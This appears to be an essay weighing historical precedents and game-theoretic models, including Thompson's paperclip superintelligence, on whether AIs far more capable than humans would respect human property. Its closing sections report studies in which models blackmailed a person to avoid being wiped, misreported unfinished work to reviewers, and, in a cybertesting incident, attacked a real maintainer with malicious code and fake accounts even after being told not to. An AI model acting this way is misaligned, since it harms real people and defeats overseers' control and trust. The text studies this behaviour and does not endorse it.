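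In England's dissolution of the monasteries, other property owners mostly joined in. In the 1530s England had more than 800 religious houses, which held around a quarter of the country's landed wealth. In 1536 Parliament closed the smaller ones and gave their property to Henry VIII. Over the next four years royal officials pressed the larger ones to surrender, and the last closed in 1540. Most monks and nuns received pensions, but three abbots who resisted were executed. The king soon began selling the land to pay for wars, and most of it eventually went to nobles, gentry and merchants.

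If the other owners had simply divided this quarter of all landed wealth among themselves, the earlier calculation for Hanson's argument suggests that fear would have deterred them only if joining in raised their own risk of losing everything by more than 25 percentage points. They seem to have thought the risk was much lower. They typically paid about twenty years' rent for former monastery land, which they wouldn't have done if they had expected the king to take it back soon.

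In 1536 perhaps 30,000 people in the north of England joined a rebellion, the Pilgrimage of Grace, partly to defend the monasteries. The seizures spread, but mostly to other church property. Henry's son took the endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead, and later rulers took land from bishops. By contrast, when a law of 1536 stopped lay landowners from leaving most of their land by will, they complained so strongly that Parliament restored much of that right in 1540.

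The buyers soon made the seizure very hard to undo. Henry's daughter Mary, a devout Catholic, became queen in 1553 and brought England back under the pope's authority. But Parliament would not give up the land, and in 1554 the pope's representative had to agree that its new owners could keep it.

The long-run economic effects may even have been good. Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer (2021) used a royal survey of church income from 1535 to compare parishes where monasteries had owned a lot with parishes where they had owned little. Parishes more affected by the dissolution later had more textile mills, more people working outside agriculture and more inventors of farming equipment. They favour the explanation that monasteries had rarely sold land and rented it out under old customary terms, while the new owners could trade and reorganise it.

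Comparing parishes can't rule out the harm that Assadi worries about. If the dissolution had made every landowner in England nervous, investment would have fallen in all parishes alike, and the comparison would miss it. Still, a general collapse in confidence would be hard to reconcile with the brisk market in monastery land, and England did not suffer anything like Russia's collapse after 1917.

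Other owners could stay calm because the line between religious houses and lay landowners was clear, and landowners were in no danger of ending up on the wrong side of it. The government also gave reasons that applied only to religious houses, such as corruption and loyalty to Rome, and it acted through a Parliament full of lay landowners who stood to gain. The line between humans and AIs would be at least as clear.

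The comparison offers people some reassurance, though. There were only about 12,000 monks, nuns and friars, and few other landowners had bought their estates from a monastery. AIs, by contrast, would have bought much of their property from humans, which would make human ownership harder to cancel. The pensions also suggest that a strong party may pay its victims something if that is cheaper than fighting them. In the AXRP interview, Assadi said that if people and AIs fight a war, we might end up "like the Cherokees or something", with less than we were supposed to get but not nothing.

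### How many separate cases are there?

These studies contain fewer independent cases than their totals suggest. Spirling analysed about 600 treaties, but the United States was the stronger party in nearly all of them, so they mostly show how one country behaved as it grew. Many of the alliances that faced a war faced one of the two world wars. Governments that seized oil companies in the 1970s watched each other do it. If each group of related cases counts only once, there may be no more than about a dozen independent tests, all of them involving only human parties.

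A count of treaties also leaves out some of the worst cases, such as the Tasmanians, who never had the chance to sign one. The stronger side usually wrote the documents, too. American officials drafted the treaties in English, so Spirling's measure reflects the wording rather than what the other side thought it had agreed to. The Cherokee are unusual in having left their own newspaper, petitions and court filings, which may be one reason their removal is much better known than that of many smaller nations.

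Whether a treaty seems to have been kept also depends on when we stop watching. Britain largely left its treaties with Indian princes in place until 1947, but independent India soon absorbed their states and in 1971 abolished the payments it had promised them. New Zealand's governments ignored much of the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown had signed with Māori chiefs in 1840, until a tribunal began hearing claims under it in the 1970s. *Indian Canon Originalism* traces the special method that federal courts still use to interpret Indian treaties to *Worcester v. Georgia*, decided in 1832. In 2020 the Supreme Court decided that a large part of eastern Oklahoma was still a reservation of the Creek Nation, because Congress had never clearly broken its promise of that land. The Creeks were another of the peoples whom the government had removed from the Southeast, and those who lost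 their homes in the 1830s had been dead for more than a century by the time of the ruling.

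## The size of the capability gap

In almost all the cases so far, the weaker side could harm the stronger one. The Cherokee's neighbours could fight, and a mining company could refuse to build the next mine. A wide enough capability gap might leave people with no such power over AI, so it matters how the treatment of the weak changes as the gap grows. If treatment worsens steadily, people could see the trend and might have time to respond. If it stays good until the gap passes some threshold and then collapses, a long record of good treatment would be weak evidence that it will continue.

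### Hobbes and Hume on unequal power

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes based his case for government on a rough equality among people. He argued that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thought minds were closer to equal than bodies, because prudence is only experience, which everyone gains at about the same rate. Without a government, this equality leads to war, since everyone has some hope of winning. But it also gives everyone a reason to want peace, because nobody is strong enough to be safe alone. Hobbes thought people kept their promises because they feared the consequences of breaking them.

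Each step of this argument could fail for AI. The strongest man has to sleep, but an AI with copies in many data centres has no single body to attack. An AI that pools what thousands of copies learn also gains experience much faster than any person.

In 1751 the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a case without Hobbes's equality, in which rational creatures lived among us but were so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thought common humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no right to property. They would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. He reasoned that people have rules of property because the rules are useful to them, so a rule that restrained the strong without benefiting them would never take hold.

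On this account, a party ten times stronger than its neighbour still has a reason to be just, as long as the neighbour can make it worse off for acting unjustly. That reason disappears suddenly, at the point where the neighbour can no longer do so.

Hume thought animals were plainly in the position of his imaginary creatures, which were too weak to resist humans. But Europeans were only "tempted" to imagine that American Indians were in the same position, and they threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. The strong may therefore act as if a weaker group can't resist when it can. Forty years after Hume wrote, warriors from the northern Indian nations were still defeating American armies. Hume also observed that men have enough bodily force to keep women in slavery if they stay united, but that women are commonly able to break up the alliance. So a weaker group may keep some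 rights if enough members of the stronger group would rather side with it.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that gentle treatment by a superintelligence would not be good enough. He follows Philip Pettit in holding that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it. A kind owner's dog can roam the house only because the owner permits it. Sparrow thinks people would be in the same position under a friendly superintelligence, because only its wishes would protect them. Someone who mainly hopes to keep their house might accept that, but they would have no defence if the superintelligence changed its mind.

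### When the strong can do without the weak

The two construction firms in the earlier example can sustain cooperation if d, the weight they put on the next round, is at least (T − R)/(T − P). P is what a firm earns in each round after cooperation has broken down. For an AI, P is roughly how well it can do without people, so P would probably rise as the capability gap widened. The table keeps T at 5 and R at 3 and shows how the minimum d changes as P rises. If d is just the chance of another round, the last column gives the highest chance of the relationship ending after each round at which the firms can still sustain cooperation.

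| P | Smallest d that sustains cooperation | Highest risk that each round is the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 3 or more | none | none |

Once P reaches 3, a party that cheats gains 2 today and loses nothing later, so no amount of patience will keep it honest.

Although the required patience rises smoothly with P, behaviour may change suddenly. An AI with a d of 0.9 has reason to cooperate only until P reaches about 2.78, and its record at 2.7 would look the same as its record at 1. Cooperation would decline more gradually among many AIs with different degrees of patience, because the least patient would cheat first, which would give people some warning. Copies of a single model would probably all reach their limit at about the same time.

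A wider gap would also change T and R. A more capable AI could seize more, but it might also gain more from cooperation, for example by making human workers more productive. If all three payoffs doubled, the required d would stay the same. The danger comes from P rising towards R, and a given increase in capability could narrow that difference by a little or a lot.

### Thompson's superintelligence

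Thompson illustrates these payoffs with a story. A superintelligence wants to make as many paperclips as possible and cares nothing for people. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can accept the loss or punish it, for instance by taking the zinc back and limiting its electricity or computing power. The superintelligence does best if it steals and goes unpunished, less well if it buys, and worst if it steals and people punish it.

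The superintelligence will therefore buy the zinc if it expects punishment. But people will punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than by letting it pass. Suppose they would lose 100 by letting it pass. If they would lose 30 by punishing it, they will do so, and the superintelligence, expecting this, will buy. If they would lose 150, they will accept the theft, and the superintelligence will steal. A wider capability gap increases the loss from punishing, and the superintelligence switches from buying to stealing when that loss passes 100.

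Thompson then supposes that the superintelligence is too strong to punish and looks for other restraints, one of which is competition. If an equally strong rival nearby takes less, perhaps because it needs less zinc, people can move some of their production there. The local superintelligence then has a reason to take only as much as people will tolerate without leaving.

If people have no way to leave, the superintelligence still has a stake in what they will produce later. Here Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler does better by taxing people than by plundering them. Suppose people make 100 tonnes of zinc a year. If the superintelligence takes all of it, they lose most of their reason to work and make only 20 tonnes a year from then on, which it also takes. If it takes only 40 tonnes, they go on making 100. In the earlier notation, T is 100, R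 is 40 and P is 20, so it will prefer the tax if

d ≥ (100 − 40)/(100 − 20) = 0.75.

If d is 0.9, the tax is worth 40/(1 − 0.9) = 400 tonnes in today's terms, while taking everything is worth 100 + (0.9 × 20)/(1 − 0.9) = 280 tonnes. If d is 0.5, the tax is worth 80 tonnes and taking everything is worth 120. The same figures apply to the case with a rival if 20 tonnes a year of production remains after people flee.

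Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. That is plausible for a system that expects to last, but AI companies now replace their models often, and a system that expected to be replaced soon might have little reason to wait. Thompson also suggests that a superintelligence might commit to a fixed tax, because people who trusted the limit would invest more and produce more zinc.

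Someone with this protection can still have a very bad life. Thompson points out that slavery fits the model equally well, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they raised output. The history of slavery gives some reason to doubt this. Sugar planters in the eighteenth-century Caribbean owned all the future output of the people they enslaved, yet in many colonies deaths far exceeded births. The planters could buy replacements from the slave ships, so they lost less when they worked people to death. In the model, cheap replacements raised P.

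In Thompson's last case, the superintelligence gets only one chance to take anything, and people make the threat described earlier, to produce no surplus until it pays in advance. Suppose it would gain 30 from the zinc after paying for it, or 15 from spending the same effort elsewhere. It will pay in advance if it values a later delivery at least half (15/30) as much as an immediate one. If it can gain 30 or more elsewhere, it will ignore people no matter how patient it is.

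Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the superintelligence, they can't leave, and the superintelligence is impatient. If these conditions were independent and each had a 30 percent chance, the chance of all three would be less than 3 percent. But a wider gap makes both punishment and escape harder, so the first two would tend to occur together. Most of the argument also depends on people making something the superintelligence wants and can't get more easily some other way.

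### If human output becomes worthless

Thompson expects comparative advantage to make this condition hold, since a superintelligence might have better uses for its computing power than running a zinc mine. But it could also build simple machines to run the mine.

Suppose the superintelligence can put such machines on the land it seizes, so that P rises from 20. If P is 35 tonnes a year after the cost of running the machines, the required d is 60/65, or 0.92. If P is 40 tonnes, no amount of patience is enough. The machines don't have to match the 100 tonnes that people produced, because people kept 60 and the superintelligence received only 40. So people could lose their protection while still being much better at mining zinc than the machines that replaced them.

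If nothing people make has any value to a superintelligence, the local superintelligence would lose nothing if they left, and a rival would have no reason to take them in. The local one would also have no stake in their future, because they produce nothing worth taxing, and no reason to pay in advance for goods it doesn't want. People who produce nothing of value might still be able to punish it, for example by cutting a power line, but Thompson's later cases assume that the gap has already made punishment useless, which would leave people in the position of Hume's imaginary creatures.

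Thompson thinks a superintelligence that needs nothing from people would have little reason to steal from them. It might still harm them by accident, for instance through pollution. Thompson argues that the greater the harm, the more reason people would have to find a way to pay it to stop. But they could pay it only if they had something it wanted.

People would still own land, minerals and places to collect sunlight even if their work had no value. Suppose a superintelligence could earn 30 a year by putting machines on their land, and seizing it would cost 100 once. With a d of 0.5, the land is worth 30/(1 − 0.5), or 60, so it isn't worth seizing. A more patient superintelligence, with a d of 0.9, would value the land at 300 and gain by seizing it. In Thompson's model, patience protects people because they will produce more later. If they produce nothing and only their land is valuable,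 patience makes seizure more attractive, so the idea that a superintelligence would think long-term should not reassure us in that case.

Assadi's argument is less exposed to this problem, because it does not depend on the value of human work.

### Tasmania

The widest gap between human societies cited in this debate is between British settlers and the people of Tasmania. Assadi suggests that conquerors tend to take more the further ahead they are, and he considers Tasmania the most plausible example of total expropriation that clearly served the conquerors' interests. In his account, rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, its small population slowly lost almost all its technology, and by 1800 the Tasmanians were like a human group from half a million years ago. They had no authorities the British could negotiate with. The British killed most of them in a short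 war and sent the rest to a penal colony, where they gradually died out.

Assadi says AI might be different from Tasmania because the capability gap there was enormous and the two sides had never shared a system of property. But historians' work contradicts parts of his account.

The British negotiated with the Aboriginal people of Tasmania as well as fighting them. The fighting was at its worst in the late 1820s. In 1830 Governor George Arthur sent more than 2,000 men in a line across the settled districts to drive the Aboriginal people out, but they captured only two. Arthur had more success with George Augustus Robinson, a builder who travelled with Aboriginal guides and persuaded groups to give themselves up.

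Alison Alexander's *Mannalargenna* describes how Robinson recruited Mannalargenna, a leader from the north-east, and promised that he would not have to go to the government's settlement on Flinders Island if he helped. Mannalargenna joined the mission but led Robinson in circles, away from the people he was looking for. The government did not honour the promise, and Mannalargenna died in captivity in 1835.

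Another leader, Tongerlongeter of the Oyster Bay nation, had fought the settlers for years. He and his allies killed or wounded about 354 colonists, or 4 percent of the invaders of their country, according to a description in AustLit's *Nicholas Clements* of a book by the historians Henry Reynolds and Nicholas Clements. By New Year's Eve 1831 he had lost an arm and all but 25 of his people, and he agreed to an armistice. Clements, in *Historic Battles and Exile in Tasmania*, says Robinson arranged the armistice and the governor received Tongerlongeter in Hobart a week later. Tongerlongeter and his people then sailed into exile on Flinders Island.

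Nobody knows exactly what the government promised, because the two sides signed no treaty. Higgins (2006) notes in *Treaty making in Van Diemen's Land* that Reynolds has argued that several Aboriginal leaders negotiated what was in effect a peace treaty. According to a history quoted in So That We Remember's *august eighteen*, the bargain was essentially that the Aboriginal people would leave their land for a time and come back under protection once there was peace.

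The exiles believed they had an agreement. In 1846 eight of them sent a *Petition to Her Majesty Queen Victoria*. They wrote that they were not prisoners but had freely given up their country after defending themselves. They said Robinson had made an agreement for them with Governor Arthur, and "we have made our part of it good". They asked the Queen not to send back a superintendent who had carried pistols, threatened to shoot them and jailed them for talking to him. The government sent about 180 people to the settlement, and roughly 130 died there. In 1847 it moved the last 47 to a site near Hobart.

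Assadi is right that no single government could speak for the whole island. The University of Tasmania's *Frontier Conflict* explains that different languages and old hostilities often divided the tribes, and that they had too few people to attack the centre of the colony. But the tribes had leaders who bargained with the British, and the exiles thought they had kept their side of the bargain and the British had not.

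### How wide was the gap?

Assadi also repeats a claim that the Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire, though he notes that others dispute it. Rebe Taylor's *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania* traces the claim's popularity to the archaeologist Rhys Jones. In 1971 Jones had argued, with support from the rubbish heaps he excavated, that the Tasmanians stopped eating scale fish about 4,000 years ago. When he added the claim about fire in 1977, he had no archaeological evidence for it. The claim rests on a few ambiguous historical sources, and it spread partly because Jones narrated a successful film, *The Last Tasmanian*. Nobody doubts that the Tasmanians used fire skilfully, and Aboriginal Heritage Tasmania's *Aboriginal Cultural Burning* lists hunting, communication and land management among the uses they made of it.

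There is an Aboriginal Tasmanian community today, though Assadi called the Tasmanians basically extinct in the AXRP interview. Many of its members descend from families of Aboriginal women and seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait. Assadi mentioned one small population with this ancestry, but said genetic evidence did not support many other people's claims to Tasmanian descent. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, some of whom have roots elsewhere. People argue about who belongs to the community, but in 1995 the state parliament returned several pieces of land to it, including the site near Hobart where the last exiles had lived.

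Between 1890 and 1905, according to *The first stone and the last Tasmanian*, the anthropologists Edward Tylor and Henry Ling Roth used letters and artefacts from colonial contacts to develop the ideas that the Tasmanians were relics of the earliest stage of human culture and that they had died out. This resembles the temptation Hume described, because Europeans who saw a people as barely human would find it easier to think they owed that people nothing.

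The Tasmanians still lost their country, and most of them died. The historian Lyndall Ryan describes the war as one of the best documented on Australia's frontiers, though historians still argue about how many of the deaths were due to massacres. The timing suggests that the difference in technology doesn't fully explain the outcome. The gap was about as wide in 1803, when the British settled, as in 1832, but the number of people on each side had changed. The colony had grown to more than 20,000. The Oyster Bay and Big River nations had once had well over 1,000 members, perhaps 2,000, but only forty or fifty were left by 1831, according to the estimate in So That We Remember's *october thirtyone*.

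The British bargained while the Tasmanians could still kill shepherds and burn farms, but ignored the bargain once the survivors were a small group confined to an island. This looks a lot like Hume's threshold, but the Tasmanians reached it by losing people rather than by falling further behind in technology.

New Zealand's history supports this reading. When Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi, only eight years after Tongerlongeter's exile, the Māori also lacked British industry and ships, but they had muskets and outnumbered the settlers by perhaps forty to one. They later lost much of their land as settlers arrived in large numbers.

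Tasmania is better evidence about a weakening partner than about an extreme capability gap. Even there, the weaker side fought a much larger one for years and made it negotiate. In every human precedent, the weaker people could do some harm at the start, so history offers some evidence about the approach to Hume's threshold but almost none about life far beyond it.

### Amazon, the ice cream seller and the next leap

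Some differences in ability may matter more than others. If AIs surpassed people by as much as creatures with language surpass ants, people might be unable to take part in any agreements AIs used to keep the peace among themselves.

Assadi answers that a big difference in organisation need not be a barrier when both sides start out under the same property law, and gives the example of an ice cream seller who is safe from Amazon. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan accepted this as evidence that few differences are real leaps, but he did not think it showed that no leaps remain. He argued that language gave humans something no other animal had, and that it would be a strange coincidence if we already had every ability of that kind. He added that humans were the first species to build a technological civilisation, which suggests that we are only just clever enough to do so.

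Assadi replied that something other than a lack of intelligence might have held back other species. Octopuses, for example, are clever but not social. Humans might also have become cleverer than civilisation required because of something unrelated, such as learning to aim projectiles. But he agreed that we are very unlikely to be the cleverest creatures possible. He joked that a standard rule of probability gave a one in two chance that the last leap had already happened, though a single past case is weak evidence for any such estimate.

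Filan seems right about this. The ice cream seller is also a weak example because Amazon, though much better organised than he is, isn't stronger than the police. In Thompson's terms, the seller lives in a world where punishment still works. A closer test is the East India Company, which outgrew the authorities around it in Bengal.

The next leap is hard to predict. Filan's best suggestion was that AIs might run accurate simulations of each other. Assadi saw the appeal, saying he would like to run a potential business partner through a thousand situations to see whether they would defraud him. They also discussed merging two minds into one, which Assadi thought sounded exciting but had no obvious use. Another possibility was acausal coordination, in which parties who can't communicate each work out what the other would do and then act as if they had made a deal. Assadi found this believable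 only if each side knew enough to simulate the other. Otherwise, he said, he could invent a trading partner with any wishes he liked.

Accurate simulation would be a problem for Assadi's own argument. If AIs could simulate a thief and see that it would never turn on them, they would have less to fear from a theft of human property. Assadi thought people could take part too, because AIs could simulate an uploaded human brain or a model trained on human data. That would let AIs check whether they could trust people, but people could check the AIs only if someone they trusted ran the simulations for them.

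Filan noted that several further leaps might be safer for people than one. If AIs expected a later generation to make a leap they couldn't make themselves, they would have reason to protect those left behind, since they would be among them. If only one leap remained, the AIs that made it would have no successors to fear. Filan thought exactly one remaining leap was as unlikely as none. But any finite series has a last leap, and people would have to live with whoever made it from then on. At that point, Filan said, Assadi's argument has to rely on the threat of a strike by less capable AIs.

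Assadi's other reply was that upgrades might let people make the leap as well. Even if people were harder to upgrade than AIs, he thought this mattered less for owners than for workers. An employer has no reason to pay for a worker's upgrade when an AI would do the job more cheaply. People with a lot of property might pay for their own upgrades to protect it, but they would have to do so while they still owned it.

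## The lack of shared biology and culture

People who could safely rob a weaker neighbour usually don't, partly because they would feel bad about it. Hume thought common humanity would make people gentle even towards creatures too weak to resist them. An AI may have no such feeling. This matters more if restraint in human history came mostly from feeling than if it came mostly from causes that would affect anything able to plan ahead.

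### Four causes of restraint

Some writers on AI accepted part of Hanson's argument about law after listing what stops a majority from robbing a minority. Two of the causes they listed would apply to almost any agent.

One deterrent is the fear of punishment. Law is roughly a promise by a very large group to side with the victim in any smaller conflict. Anyone who wants to break that promise has to recruit a majority in secret. Each person they approach might report them, and may face punishment just for keeping quiet. As more people join, someone is more likely to notice, and everyone else will take the plot more seriously. The other deterrent is the fear of becoming the next victim, which Hanson also relies on.

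Compassion and conformity may be specific to humans. If voters could take everything from a powerless minority and be guaranteed that life would then go back to normal, most would probably still refuse out of compassion. Conformity also keeps people out of plots that nobody around them has joined. But this protection is unreliable, because once enough people have changed sides, the rest follow faster. AIs might be at least as conformist as people, because copying others makes more sense when their judgement is good, and the others around an AI might have excellent judgement.

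We can't learn from the safety of old people which of these causes is at work, because we would expect it under all four. Suppose someone thinks law and affection are equally likely to explain why minorities keep their property. The elderly would almost certainly keep theirs under either explanation, so their safety leaves the odds unchanged. A group that most people dislike is a better test. Such a group might have a 70 percent chance of keeping its property if the explanation is law, but only 20 percent if it is affection. Finding that the group kept its property would then raise the chance that law is the explanation from 50 percent to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or 78 percent.

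### People whom few would mind robbing

So the useful cases are people for whom the majority feels little sympathy, such as criminals, hated minorities, foreigners in wartime and the dead.

Until 1870, English law made convicted felons forfeit their possessions to the Crown. Since then, burglars sent to prison have generally been able to keep their houses. Few people feel much affection for burglars, so this is some evidence that property law can protect people even when others feel little affection for them, though many burglars have families who would also suffer if the house were taken.

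People often carry out the wishes of the dead, who can't punish anyone and have nothing more to offer. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, mainly to lend to young tradesmen, and asked the cities to keep the funds going for two hundred years. The cities more or less did, and by 1990 the two funds held about $7 million. Courts enforce wills partly because the living want others to respect their own wills one day. This is encouraging for people who might live among AIs and have nothing to sell them. But AIs would lack that reason to respect people's wishes, because no AI expects to become human. The dead also have living heirs who can go to court for them.

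Foreigners and their descendants have often done worse. In 1942 the United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, to leave the west coast for camps. Many had only days to sell their farms, shops and fishing boats, and got a fraction of their value. The government left most German and Italian Americans in their homes, although it was at war with Germany and Italy too. The Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1944. Congress paid modest compensation after the war, and in 1988 it apologised and granted each survivor $20,000. The law failed to protect them when fear and dislike were strongest, but it survived and later provided some redress.

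Disliked groups probably do better under law than without it, though nobody can observe the alternative. But a majority can still take a lot from such a group through fines, licences and biased courts while claiming to act justly.

People who lack empathy cheat more than others, but most of them are not much more dangerous to live with. We can learn little from their behaviour about a society in which nobody cared about anyone else, because they live among people who do have empathy and under rules designed for such people.

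### What protects the old

Retired people are the most popular reassuring precedent, but much of their security rests on facts about human life that AIs would not share.

A law that took everything from people at 70 would apply to today's 40-year-old workers in thirty years, so they have a reason to oppose it. Assadi's AIs also expect to become obsolete, but a rule that protected only AIs would be enough for them.

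Family ties can sometimes restrain even a brutal government, and humans would have no such ties to AIs. In 1939 the Nazis began secretly killing disabled and mentally ill patients in German institutions. Relatives became suspicious and some protested. In August 1941 Bishop Clemens August von Galen condemned the killings from the pulpit, and Hitler halted the gassings later that month, after about 70,000 deaths. Doctors continued to kill patients more quietly, with drugs and starvation. The deportation of Germany's Jews met far less protest, but in early 1943 non-Jewish women gathered in Berlin's Rosenstrasse to demand the return of their Jewish husbands, and the authorities released nearly all of the men. Historians disagree about how much the protests achieved in either case. But the patients had no power of their own, and what little protection they had came largely from relatives whom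 the regime did not want to anger.

Old people can also protect themselves by voting. About three-quarters of Americans over 65 vote in presidential elections, compared with about half of those under 25. Voting could still protect humans among AIs that felt nothing for them, but only while the AIs obeyed the governments that humans elected.

One reply is that taxpayers support the old without much affection for them. An American with a six-figure income pays roughly a fifth of it to old people through taxes. Few would give that much voluntarily, least of all to a millionaire retiree they had never met. They pay because becoming an outlaw or leaving the country would be worse, though they might leave if the tax rate were 99 percent. On this view, humans should offer AIs better terms than their alternatives, just as Peru seeks a trade deal with China instead of trying to make every future Chinese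 leader love Peru.

Enforcement explains why an individual pays the tax that funds pensions, but not why taxpayers as a group keep it. People of working age outnumber the retired and could vote to abolish pensions. They probably don't partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. A single AI would also pay if everyone else supported enforcing the tax. But if AIs held most of the power, they would decide together whether to have the tax at all.

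Greece's experience gives some idea of how old people fare when outsiders have a say in policy. From 2010, Greek governments repeatedly cut pensions to meet the terms of loans from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund. The lenders had no parents in Greece and did not face Greek voters. They demanded deep cuts but didn't ask Greece to abolish pensions, and the country could not have afforded to keep pensions at their previous level anyway.

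Supporting humans might at least become cheap. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 1 percent of its output would equal everything it produces today. Even an AI that cared about people only slightly might be willing to give them that much, but one that didn't care at all would want to keep it, so a small amount of goodwill could make a very large difference.

### A safeguard that often failed

Shared biology has not reliably protected people from conquest or expulsion, so its absence between humans and AI is less alarming than it would otherwise be. Both sides were human in every conquest and expulsion so far. Spaniards and Aztecs had children together, but this did little to save the Aztec state.

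Close kinship has also failed to protect people. Slaveholders in the American South fathered children with women they had enslaved, and often kept those children as property or sold them. In England until the late nineteenth century, a wife's earnings and movable possessions normally belonged to her husband, and he controlled any land she brought to the marriage. Husbands presumably loved many of their own mothers, sisters and daughters, yet the law took property from women for centuries. Parliament changed it in 1870 and 1882, without a war, when men held every seat and cast every vote in parliamentary elections.

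Without shared biology and culture, AIs would lack a safeguard that often failed among people, mostly when the strong had decided that the weak were a different kind of person or when they had a lot to gain.

### Seizures with and without hatred

AIs may also lack some of the motives behind the worst human cases. In 1972 Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, gave most of the country's Asian residents, who ran much of its trade and industry, ninety days to leave. His government handed their shops and factories to soldiers and supporters, many of whom had no idea how to run them, and production collapsed. Resentment of a richer minority had made the expulsion popular. An AI without envy or racial hatred would have had less reason to do it.

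Assadi also blames racism for the removal of the Cherokee and irrational ideologies for most wars of extermination. If these are the main causes of total expropriation, history makes AI look more dangerous than it is. But the settlers in Georgia also wanted land to farm, and people have driven out their neighbours without hating them.

In the Scottish Highlands, for example, chiefs had long let clansmen live on their land partly because they needed them to fight. After the British army crushed the last Jacobite rising in 1746, Parliament stripped the chiefs of their courts and private armies, so they had much less use for a large number of tenants. Sheep farmers offered higher rents. Over the following century, landowners evicted many thousands of people, some of whom shared the chief's surname and believed that clan membership gave them a right to stay. Between 1807 and 1821, the managers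 of the Sutherland estate moved thousands of tenants from inland valleys to the coast. Some of these managers despised the tenants as backward, but the estate moved them mainly to make more money.

An AI could reason about people as the landowners reasoned about their tenants. It might not want farmland, but it could want sites for data centres and solar panels, and its copies could multiply much faster than settlers did. An AI's lack of hatred would protect people most where they were still useful or needed few resources, and less where they occupied something valuable.

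### How alien is AI?

The argument so far has assumed that AIs would have few human feelings. In some ways, though, current AI systems are very close to us. They learn mainly from human writing, including racist propaganda, and know far more about our laws, jokes and religions than Cortés knew about the Aztecs when he landed. But knowing about a value is different from holding it, so developers train their models further to act on particular values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training.

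Assadi thinks property can be secure without affection or shared values, so his argument could hold even if this training failed. But the training's success matters a great deal to anyone who hopes AIs will be kind to people.

Researchers who work with current models every day have different impressions of how well aligned they are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most of them fairly well aligned. He would probably trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection over what a typical human would want, though he calls it a close call. He is still very worried about future models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that play down problems in their own work and write reports that convince reviewers that unfinished work is complete. Sometimes this happens even when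 reviewers have been told to look for exactly this kind of cheating.

### Teaching values

Experiments can test whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied misbehaviour in older Claude models. In one fictional scenario, the models discovered that the man about to wipe them was having an affair, and they sometimes chose to blackmail him.

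The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations similar to those in three tests. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples included more of the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The most efficient training used conversations in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a person facing a dilemma. It reduced misbehaviour to about 1 percent, using about one twenty-eighth as much text as it took to get the same result with examples resembling the tests. It also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit.

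This is encouraging because the advice conversations looked quite unlike the tests, so the model seems to have learned something more general than "don't blackmail people in this story". But Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models, and they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.

Researchers suspect that the blackmail came partly from human culture. When a model's safety training does not cover a situation, the model may treat it as the start of a dramatic story and act as an AI in science fiction would. In a related test, one model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Shared culture can therefore cause trouble as well as prevent it, because people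 have written many stories about machines that turn on their makers.

Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar attempt to influence a model by training it on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in closely related situations, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later training. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so both results may be right, but a method that works in one setting can't be relied on to work in another.

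It is also hard to know which lesson a model has drawn from its training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different descriptions of the values they were meant to have, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models could still end up with different values. Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which makes its motives harder to check.

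### Knowing that someone is real

An incident in July 2026 bears more directly on how an AI might treat people in its way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

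Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack by recreating the situation without internet access. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

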